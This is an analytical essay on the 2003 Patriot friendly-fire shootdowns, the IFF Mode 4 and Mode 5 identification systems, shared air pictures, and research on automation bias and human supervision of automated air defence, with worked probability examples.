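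A Defense Science Board task force listed Mode 4 first among several shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. Government Executive described an Army briefing that listed similar problems. In earlier exercises, so many radars had queried the same transponders that the transponders became overloaded and stopped answering. The task force wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft. Mode 5 was the longer-term replacement.

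The task force was just as critical of the shared air picture. The communication links and means of matching tracks needed to produce one did not exist, although people tended to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes exchanged data, agreed on which tracks were the same object and saw a common result. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and in some cases even that was weak. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had found similar communications problems. The services used different message formats, different terms and different rules for deciding which tracks matched.

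The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy. The system worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require operating this way. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

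### One in 20,500, or 18 per cent

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft over 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,500 sorties. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The first rate is the relevant one for a pilot about to take off, and the second for a commander who knows only that a battery has just fired.

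The two are linked by a short formula:

friendly share of shots = (friends × error rate) / (friends × error rate + enemies × detection rate)

Here a "shot" means an engagement, however many missiles it uses. The error rate is the chance that a friendly sortie ends with Patriot firing at it, and the detection rate is the chance that Patriot engages an enemy missile. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine, so the detection rate was 1:

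(41,000 × 1/20,500) / (41,000 × 1/20,500 + 9 × 1) = 2 / (2 + 9) = 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

The share was high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Even a tiny error rate could produce mistakes across 41,000 flights, and there were only nine missiles to shoot down correctly. The table applies the same formula to different numbers. Its last row uses invented figures for the kind of mass attack that automatic mode was meant for.

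| Case | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Error rate | Expected friends hit | Friendly share of shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| The same war with a tenth of the errors | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 205,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Mass missile attack | 2,000 | 500 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

The same error rate can therefore make a system look reckless in one war and almost flawless in another. Reducing the friendly share to 1 per cent in Iraq in 2003 would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. Tests of a few hundred flights could not have shown whether Patriot met that standard.

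Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, so any shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile was bound to be a mistake. Nobody could have been sure on the third night of the war that Iraq would fire none, but the outcome supports the RAF board's view that the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat.

These numbers are rough. Many of the 41,000 sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500. Several batteries could also observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board thought the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so the chance of an error per observation was far lower. Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the errors were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about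 0.2 to 7 expected shootdowns, which gives a friendly share of 3 to 45 per cent. The errors may well not have been independent, since the batteries all ran the same software.

### Which explanation is best?

Faulty IFF is the most convincing explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have stopped Patriot from classifying the aircraft as a missile and engaging it. But an IFF failure cannot have been enough by itself to cause a shootdown. If Mode 4 performed as badly across the war as the Defense Science Board believed, many friendly aircraft must have failed to reply, yet Patriot fired on hardly any of them. The Tornado sent no reply and also fit an overly broad description of a missile. The published findings do not report a transponder failure on the F/A-18.

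Faulty classification contributed to both cases, and the Army had more warning of it than of any other problem. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would probably have saved the Tornado, even with its IFF not working. They would also have made the battery more likely to miss a real missile, but that added risk looks small against Iraq in 2003. Classification explains less about the F/A-18, since nobody has established whether the software mislabelled a real target or generated a false one.

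The Army's board of inquiry put much of the blame on training. It called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard" and criticised drills that taught routines instead of judgement. The Army briefing added that, over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. The Times described the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced, while the RAF board called it fully trained. Both could be right if the crew had completed a course that prepared it for the wrong things. The RAF board said the training had covered generic threats, with too little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms.

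It is harder to say that better training would have saved White. Echo was a well-regarded battery, and its brigade commander had praised it to Riggs before the invasion. Its soldiers had been struggling with false tracks for weeks and knew more about the problem than most Patriot crews. But they lacked time on 2 April, and they had no way to rehearse with the kind of false track that fooled them.

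Command failures occurred throughout. The Army sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. Knowledge of false tracks in Jordan did not reach other units that needed it. Commanders responded to the first shootdown with a workaround that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the inquiry also found breaches of standard launch procedure in the F/A-18 case, but Central Command gave no details, so it is impossible to tell how serious they were.

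Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory tried to combine these explanations. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked for the study after the shootdowns. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry reports, interviewing experts and watching Patriot crews train.

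By the team's account, the designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. The Army's habit since 1991 of trusting software with known faults made this worse. The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The team recommended rethinking the operators' role and building much greater expertise.

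This is persuasive as a history of how the Army came to depend on software it had reason to doubt. It relies on earlier inquiries for many of its facts, and it can't show which step in the sequence of events decided either case. Those inquiries had already reconstructed what happened, so Vane wanted to know why the incidents had become almost inevitable.

Either a working transponder or a tighter definition of an anti-radiation missile would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. For the F/A-18, confusion over modes is the best-supported immediate cause if Hawley's account of the order is right. Whatever was on the screen, the launchers could not fire until the tactical director's order made them ready. Human control failed in a different way each time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire and accepted the machine's label, while the tactical director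 in the F/A-18 case thought the decision to fire was still to come.

### The reprimand

An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general officer, which can damage a career, for not stopping the engagement. It reasoned that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile in flight.

Hawley thought this was unwarranted and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew the target was a friendly aircraft, while the officer had reports from two batteries, a display that agreed with them and a predicted impact on American soldiers. In both shootdowns, Hawley argued, the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

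The board had a point, since evidence that the target was too slow for a ballistic missile may have been one button away, and the officers of the battery to the south did look before firing. But they were farther from the supposed impact and had longer to think. To abort, the tactical director would have had to doubt, within seconds, a threat that everyone else in the battalion seemed to be confirming. A reprimand would also not have changed the standby arrangement, which could have led the next officer into the same mistake.

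The recommendation seems to have had no effect, since Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### The Air Force takes over

On 5 April, three days after White's death, the coalition's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, said that his forces had taken every measure to avoid such incidents but could not always rule them out in battlefield conditions (Burnham, *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*). He overstated the precautions, given what some Patriot crews already knew about their screens.

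Other changes took longer. The Army briefing advised crews to run Patriot manually and to make every effort not to leave batteries on their own. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's findings, recommended changing the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure would trigger the cockpit warning, and having each aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so making a launcher ready no longer amounts to permission to fire.

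The most drastic change came straight after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away all of the Patriot units' authority to engage. A battery could then fire only when an Air Force controller approved that specific shot. The units had already been under the Air Force's operational control, but they had kept the right to fire in self-defence, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had used.

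This protected friendly aircraft from a repeat of either incident, provided the controller had better information than the battery. It also put at risk Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles, which had been working well, because these missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to report a target, wait for a controller to check it and still intercept. Hawley thought the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. In the formula's terms, the Air Force cut the error rate but risked a steep fall in the detection rate.

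A missed missile could have caused far greater losses than the two shootdowns, which killed three airmen. Army commanders credited the interception on 20 March alone with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Patriot never fired again in the Iraq war, and no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how many would have got through while a battery waited for permission to fire. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

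## Repairing identification after 2003: new codes and a shared air picture

The Air Force made friendly aircraft safer by taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire, but this did not make them easier to recognise. In 2005 the Defense Science Board wanted to improve the evidence used to identify aircraft, starting with IFF.

### What Mode 5 changed

A Mode 4 reply carried so little information that a random guess would have been right one time in sixteen. Mode 5 encrypts the reply as well as the query. It also changes its codes every few seconds, whereas Mode 4 kept the same code for a day, according to Aviation Today (2019). A recorded reply therefore becomes useless within seconds. But time-dependent codes work only if the clocks at both ends match, so a clock error can also stop a friendly aircraft from replying.

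Mode 5 also uses a new signal, with what the defence magazine Armada International describes as modern modulation and coding. These techniques generally let a receiver recover a message even when interference has damaged part of it. Frank Whiston, the director of IFF at a Raytheon division, told Aviation Today that Mode 4 struggled at long range, especially with aircraft in close formation. He was selling the replacement, but the complaint is plausible because aircraft flying close together reply at almost the same moment. A Mode 5 transponder waits for a random interval before it replies, so replies are less likely to overlap.

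Mode 5's last query before weapon release could save a pilot who had forgotten to switch the transponder back from standby, but not one whose aircraft had no power or the wrong key.

Finally, a Mode 5 transponder can report its position. Slides from Telephonics, which makes IFF equipment, describe a receiver that picks up these transmissions and gives the aircraft's GPS position without sending a query. Listening adds no traffic to the channel, and the reported position makes it easier to match the aircraft to a track, provided the aircraft's GPS is working.

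### Sixteen years to replace a code

The Army, Navy and Air Force each started their own Mode 5 programme. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* warned in 2004 that the most important thing to test was whether the services' equipment worked together, and called for the test plans to include "stressing overload situations".

Two years later there was still no common plan. According to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the equipment the Navy tested in 2006 met neither NATO nor American standards, but the Navy approved initial production anyway. DOT&E saw a "great risk" that Mode 5 might fail at its main purpose, preventing fratricide.

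In July 2009 the Navy had to downgrade a planned full operational test because the Air Force's F-15 fighters were not ready. DOT&E reported false targets, targets that swapped track identities, poor reliability and several incompatibilities with Aegis. A test in October and November 2011 went better. Bad weather cut it short, but Mode 5 was a significant improvement on Mode 4. DOT&E still noted short battery life and difficulty loading the cryptographic keys, a problem Mode 4 also had. DOT&E's most serious warning was that faults in connecting Mode 5 to Aegis "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences".

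The largest test took place off the American east coast in June 2013. Over two weeks, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties with Mode 5 equipment from several manufacturers. Most of it worked together, including the sets on F-15s, F-16s, Army helicopters and Navy radar planes. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* attributes the remaining problems mainly to Patriot and Aegis. Neither could make full use of the last query before firing, although these were the systems that most needed a final check on a target's identity. The Aegis ship could not take part at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The details are classified.

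After a trial on a NATO radar plane, an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that companies had read the same specification "differently". The plane's interrogator worked with every participant once an engineer had adjusted some codes.

American forces reached an initial Mode 5 capability in 2014 and planned a full one for the 2020 fiscal year. The National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020, but some allies had barely begun. NCI Agency's *Agency kicks off work on Bulgarian NATO Combat Identification System upgrades* (2020) records that the project to upgrade Bulgaria's radars, aircraft and ships held its first meeting in January 2020. DOT&E's assessment of upgrades to the F-35 fighter later reported that testers had finished checking the cybersecurity of the jet's Mode 5. That is reassuring about tampering,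 but it does not show how well Mode 5 identifies aircraft in a crowded battle.

### A crowded channel

IFF shares its two frequencies with civil air traffic control and airliners' collision-avoidance systems, so an exchange can fail even when everyone's equipment works.

Radartutorial's *SSR system problems* explains that when two aircraft close together in distance and direction reply to the same query, their replies can overlap and the ground station may be unable to decode them. Engineers call this garbling. A civil reply lasts 20.75 microseconds, in which a radio signal travels about 6.2 kilometres. Because the query travels out and the reply travels back, two aircraft in the same beam can garble each other's replies whenever their distances from the station differ by less than half that, or about 3.1 kilometres, and aircraft in an ordinary formation fly much closer together.

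An interrogator also receives replies meant for other interrogators, because transponders reply in all directions. These stray replies, called "fruit", arrive at random times relative to the interrogator's own queries, while replies to those queries arrive after nearly the same delay each time. The interrogator can filter out most fruit by sending several queries and keeping only the replies with a consistent delay, but this takes time and adds more queries to the channel.

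A transponder also cannot accept a new query while it is handling another. If each query occupied it for a ten-thousandth of a second and 1,000 queries arrived each second, it would be unavailable about 9 per cent of the time. In Europe, monitors compare aircraft's peak reply rates with the capacity that international standards require. ICAO's *Examples of RF transmissions in Europe* says that measurements from the ground miss some replies and seldom show what caused a rate to exceed that capacity.

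On 5 and 10 June 2014, aircraft vanished from the screens of control centres in seven Central European cities, including Vienna, Prague and Munich. The *Annual Safety Review 2014* of EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, attributes the losses to a system that queried transponders at rates beyond their design limits. According to Fox News (2015), more than a dozen aircraft disappeared briefly, and controllers guided pilots by voice. EASA thought the source was most probably a system under test or in an unusual mode, and very unlikely to be a military exercise. Two transponder models were affected most, although both met the required standard. The many ground stations in the region had already brought the query frequency close to saturation.

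The reply frequency is crowded as well. For *Analyzing Aircraft Surveillance Signal Quality at the 1090 Megahertz Radio Frequency*, Sun and Hoekstra (2020) recorded it for 30 seconds every half hour on 29 January 2020, using a receiver in Delft, in the Netherlands. In the daytime, 60 to 75 per cent of ADS-B messages, the position reports that civil aircraft broadcast automatically, contained errors. The paper puts the share of signals that overlapped at about 30 per cent in one passage and 80 per cent in another. The error rates come from civil traffic in one busy region, so they do not carry over to Mode 5.

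Civil controllers can tolerate such losses because aircraft repeat their messages. An airliner broadcasts its position twice a second. Even if 70 per cent of the messages failed independently, the chance of losing ten in a row would be only about 3 per cent. A battery that must fire within a few seconds gets fewer attempts. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025) report in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* that the American aviation regulator prohibited drones from using ADS-B because of congestion on this frequency.

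Air defences themselves add to the crowding. The Army's briefing on the 2003 war described too many radars querying the same transponders. New Patriot software that the Army began testing in July 2015 also sent too many queries, and its IFF performed worse than the previous version's. DOT&E's *Patriot* reports that the Army corrected the software and would verify the fix in the next round of tests.

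### Five links at 98 per cent

A defence can confirm a friendly aircraft only if all of the following hold:

- The aircraft's transponder is working.
- Both ends have the correct code loaded.
- The signal path is clear in both directions.
- The interrogator can read the reply.
- The system attaches the reply to the right track.

Suppose each link works 98 per cent of the time, and each fails independently of the others. The chance that all five work is

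0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904.

So about one friend in ten goes unconfirmed, although no single link looks unreliable. Perfecting one link would raise the share of friends confirmed to only 92 per cent. Mode 5 mainly improves two links, the signal path and the readability of the reply, and perfecting both would raise the share to 94 per cent. To confirm 99 friends in 100, every link would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

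Real links do not fail independently. This can help: if all the faults fell on the same unlucky 2 per cent of aircraft, the other 98 per cent would identify themselves. But the 98 per cent for each link is an average over quiet days and bad ones, and a crowded sky weakens several links together. There are more replies to overlap, more queries for each transponder to handle and more tracks to confuse. Say that in a large battle the signal path works 90 per cent of the time, the reply is readable 80 per cent of the time, and the system picks the right track 85 per cent of the time, while the transponder and code links stay at 98. Then

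0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59.

Now four friends in ten go unconfirmed. With 200 friendly aircraft and ten enemies in the sky, about 82 friends and all ten enemies would be silent, so a silent track would be a friend nine times out of ten. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is right. IFF loses much of its value when a crew has no time to identify aircraft any other way.

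Repeating the query overcomes only some failures. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only once in a thousand times. Repetition helps with garbling, because the next reply may come through clean, but not when an aircraft has a dead transponder or is still using yesterday's key, because it will not answer any of the queries.

A wrong key can also affect a whole squadron. If four aircraft each failed independently one time in ten, all four would be silent together once in 10,000 flights. But if one technician loaded the same bad key into all four, they would return as a silent formation, which looks much more like a raid than one silent aircraft does.

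### Sharing tracks

Networks that share tracks are useful because a second radar, in a different place, may have received a valid reply that the battery missed.

Link 16 is the encrypted data network through which American and allied aircraft, ships and ground units exchange tracks. Each unit keeps its own tracks and sends the others a summary of their position, speed and identity. A unit that receives a track compares it with those it already holds. If two tracks agree closely enough, the system treats them as one object and shows one symbol.

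"Closely enough" is the hard part. Suppose two radars each misplace aircraft with a standard deviation of 100 metres in each horizontal direction, and the system matches any two reports that lie within a set distance of each other. For a single comparison, the approximate error rates would be:

| Matching distance | One aircraft wrongly left as two tracks | Two aircraft 300 metres apart wrongly matched |
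|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 37% | 16% |
| 300 metres | 11% | 40% |
| 400 metres | 2% | 69% |

Tightening the rule for matching tracks makes the system less likely to merge neighbouring aircraft but more likely to show one aircraft as two. Real systems also compare height, speed and course over many updates, which reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

The radars also have to be aligned to the same north. If one is half a degree out, it misplaces an aircraft 100 kilometres away by about 870 metres. That is more than double the loosest distance in the table, so every aircraft that both radars detect at that range would appear twice.

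When one aircraft appears as duplicate tracks, the system may attach the IFF reply to only one of them. The screen then shows a friendly aircraft with an unidentified one beside it, and a missile fired at the unidentified track will head for the friendly aircraft. Swapped identities are worse. When a friendly and a hostile aircraft cross or fly close together, the system may continue each track with the wrong aircraft, so that the friend is labelled "hostile" with no sign of the error. This kind of swap occurred in the 2009 Mode 5 test, and the supervisor on Vincennes had made a similar error by hand when he attached a stray military reply to an airliner.

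The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability tackles the matching problem by having ships and radar planes exchange their radar measurements, not just summaries. Each computer then does the same calculation to build the same tracks, which can be precise enough for one ship to fire using another's data. But a wrong match may also appear on every ship at once and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

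The network must also carry each aircraft's identity along with its position. In the 2011 test, DOT&E found that Mode 5 identities did not always pass accurately or on time through the Cooperative Engagement Capability. In 2013, some command systems could not send Mode 5 identities over Link 16 because the services had not all installed the same version of the message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the data after the exercise, using a method DOT&E called complex and time-consuming. In a war, a radar plane might have identified an aircraft as friendly while the battery below still listed it as unknown. These connections still mattered in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet while its identification and data-sharing systems had faults.

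The Army's answer is the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects radars and launchers that used to belong to separate weapons. In a test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile target using data that the system had relayed from a Sentinel, a smaller Army radar. A Patriot crew using the system can check its own radar's data against data from a different type of radar, which the batteries that fired on Nathan White in 2003 could not do.

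A network can also make one observation look like several. If battery A reports a missile, headquarters marks the track as a missile, and battery B then sees the mark, the three apparent confirmations all come from one observation. A crew cannot tell this from three separate observations unless the system records where each identity came from. The November 2015 test showed that the network could guide a missile to a known target, but it did not show whether the network could keep dozens of friendly aircraft correctly labelled.

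### Routes home

The Defense Science Board also asked for safe return corridors. These do not depend on the IFF channel, so they work even for an aircraft with a dead transponder.

A lane for friendly aircraft stops protecting them when it moves and a fire unit misses the change. Suppose that each of the 62 Patriot fire units sent to the 2003 war independently had a 98 per cent chance of receiving a change in time. The chance that all 62 received it would be 0.98⁶², or about 29 per cent, and on average between one and two units would be working from the old lane. In practice, failures would probably cluster in units whose communications were down, as they were at the battery that shot down the Tornado.

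Commanders could keep the old lane open for a few hours after the new one starts. This would protect pilots who missed the message, but it would also give an attacker more airspace where nobody will shoot at him.

The Tornado was shot down even though it followed the published speeds and heights for corridors. A corridor protects an aircraft only if the battery's software or crew takes the corridor into account before the aircraft appears as a missile symbol.

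### What became of the 2005 recommendations

The services eventually replaced Mode 4, with a deadline 15 years after the task force reported. Corridors are a standing part of air-defence planning, but they were before 2003 too, so it is hard to say how much the recommendation changed. The shared air picture partly improved. By 2016 the Army could fire a Patriot using another radar's data. A start-up fault kept Patriot from demonstrating its Link 16 connection in a flight test that March, but other tests in the same series did demonstrate it.

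The task force expected Patriot to turn gradually into a new system called MEADS by about 2015. MEADS was to have three radars per battery, coverage in every direction and close links to other defences. The task force advised keeping Patriot in good condition in the meantime. This proved sensible, because the United States never put MEADS into service.

The Army therefore kept upgrading Patriot. DOT&E's *PAC-3* describes a version, tested until November 2017, that was meant to improve identification and Mode 5 and to reduce false tracks. Patriot hit all five of its targets in those tests, but DOT&E was still asking the Army to test it in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons, the conditions in which friendly fire happens. Patriot's software had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had put off a flight test against that kind of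 missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target.

The Army carried out the recommendation to give operators more control less completely than the others. The Weapon Safe setting gave crews a clear way to withhold consent, but using it well takes judgement. In 2017 DOT&E found that Patriot's training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had found with the three previous versions of the software.

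## Keeping a person in charge: research and rules, 2004 to 2023

After the 2003 shootdowns, both the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory wanted Patriot's operators to have more control over the decision to fire. Hawley later came to doubt that people could do this job reliably, and wrote in 2017 that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

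### What supervision demands

A supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, keep an up-to-date picture of the airspace, and step in expertly within seconds when the machine makes a mistake, and Hawley thinks people do all three badly.

If all 40 American Patriot fire units in the 2003 war were on watch for the full 30 days, they fired on a friendly aircraft once per 600 unit-days. At that rate, a single unit on watch around the clock would go about 20 months, on average, before its first such mistake. False missile symbols, like those in Kuwait, were much more common.

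Automation also gives operators less to do and more to monitor, because a complex system has more components to check. According to Hawley, people who only watch are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over. They also lose skills, as pilots do when they rely too much on automatic flight controls. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations where a person is most needed are the hardest to train for.

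Hawley borrows the term "dangerous middle ground" for systems that lie between manual control and full, reliable automation. These systems still need a person at a few critical moments, but they do so much of the work the rest of the time that the person is badly prepared to step in. Better software may not solve this, because a supervisor who sees fewer errors has less reason to expect the next one.

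An upgrade that makes a crew less likely to catch a machine's errors could still make the whole system safer. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors and the crew catches half, so 50 get through. If the upgrade cuts the errors to ten and the crew, now more trusting, catches only one, nine get through.

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Even in semi-automatic mode, a system whose crew approves everything it proposes fires at the same targets as it would with no crew. Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because a poorly trained crew can still stop a mistaken shot, though it is less likely to, especially when time is short. If Riggs's sources are right, the crews of two Patriot batteries in 2003 refused to believe missile symbols on their screens, although they came from the training system that the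 Army's board criticised.

A later test gives Hawley stronger support. Patriot crews trained until the summer of 2006 to test software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The Army also added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, similar to the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights. Hawley, whose team helped to evaluate the test, reported that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". He gave no counts. The crews had also missed their training goals, so the test can't show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from their preparation.

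Hawley's remedy is expertise, by which he means the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation instead of following a drill. His 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal describes a demonstration course his team built around deliberate practice, with experienced soldiers as instructors. The team tried it with an operational Patriot unit and judged the results positive. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs too soon, although research suggests that even basic competence takes several years of full-time work.

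### Complacency and bias

Hawley's argument draws on a large body of research, most of it from outside air defence. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review concerned mainly with pilots, cites several studies showing that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. They get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. Operators also tend to underestimate the chance that a very reliable machine will fail, such as one that fails once in 10 million hours.

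*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Boredom is only part of the explanation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A Patriot crew may therefore miss an error in a mass attack, when too much is happening, as well as on a quiet night when nothing has happened for hours. They also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This casts doubt on Hawley's remedy, although he has in mind years of practice, far more than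 the training in a typical experiment.

An automated aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared how people respond to the first failure of each kind after a run of correct advice. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Both Patriot shootdowns began with wrong advice. If a battery's software instead missed a real missile, the crew might never look for it.

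Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studies decision aids for military operators. In one of her experiments, people supervised several drones at once, and those whose aid acted unless they objected showed signs of automation bias. Patriot's automatic mode likewise acts unless the operator objects. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, also warned that decision aids can weaken accountability, because operators who think the computer is making the decision may feel less responsible for the result.

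People can lose track of a situation even when they don't trust a machine too much. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested experienced US Navy officers in demanding peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. The officers periodically lost track of what was going on, and the researchers blamed displays that didn't support them well. They designed a prototype to support the way experienced officers make decisions.

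### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment closer to the work of an air-defence crew. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants could tell them apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.

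Each person did five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit, and then ten test rounds. In the test rounds they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

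People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every one wrong.

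These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have scored 50. People who do little better than chance have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so the 23 per cent is not a rate of automation bias.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

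| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all the rounds in the table, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. When the advice was wrong, cadets showed automation bias in roughly 8 per cent of rounds and civilians in roughly 18 per cent, close to the estimates from the paper's statistical model.

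The experiment is weak evidence about under-trust, although its figures for algorithm aversion appear to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which would give about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the total in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and keeping a correct answer is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but the problem looks larger than that.

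The result for automation bias is more robust, because it held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. It still doesn't prove that military training made the difference, because the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as well-judged trust, but the advice was random in both cases, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets were trusting a description, and the Army had also described Patriot to its crews as a system to trust.

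Even the cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice. They took the survey safely at a computer in about 12 minutes, and they knew that an aircraft was coming in every round. The survey did not test how well somebody can watch a screen for eight hours, nor did it cover errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

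Extensive experience does not remove automation bias either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the design of a system's controls and displays contributes to the bias even in highly trained pilots.

### When distrust costs lives

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse. The ghost missiles in Kuwait could have led to disuse, because a crew that had seen dozens of them might have ignored a real missile, and people could have died as a result.

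Hawley takes this danger seriously, so he accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack. He describes supervisors who don't give the machine enough freedom as "too closely on-the-loop". He wants "prudent use", in which crews learn from experience when they can trust the system and when to look more closely, and commanders match the level of automation to the situation.

A short calculation shows when a human veto helps. Suppose the machine is about to fire at *h* enemies and *f* friends. The supervisor stops a share *v* of the mistaken shots. The supervisor also stops a share *w* of the correct ones, either by vetoing them or by taking too long. As before, *M* is the cost of missing an enemy and *F* is the cost of shooting a friend. The veto saves *f* × *v* × *F* and costs *h* × *w* × *M*, so it does more good than harm when

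*v* / *w* > (*h* / *f*) × (*M* / *F*).

The table is based on the assumptions that both errors are equally serious and that the supervisor catches half of the mistaken shots. For the mass attack, it uses the same invented numbers as the earlier comparison with Iraq.

| Case | Enemies | Friends | Largest share of correct shots the supervisor can afford to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 2 | 11% |
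| Mass missile attack | 500 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| The same attack, after identification breaks down | 500 | 10 | 1% |
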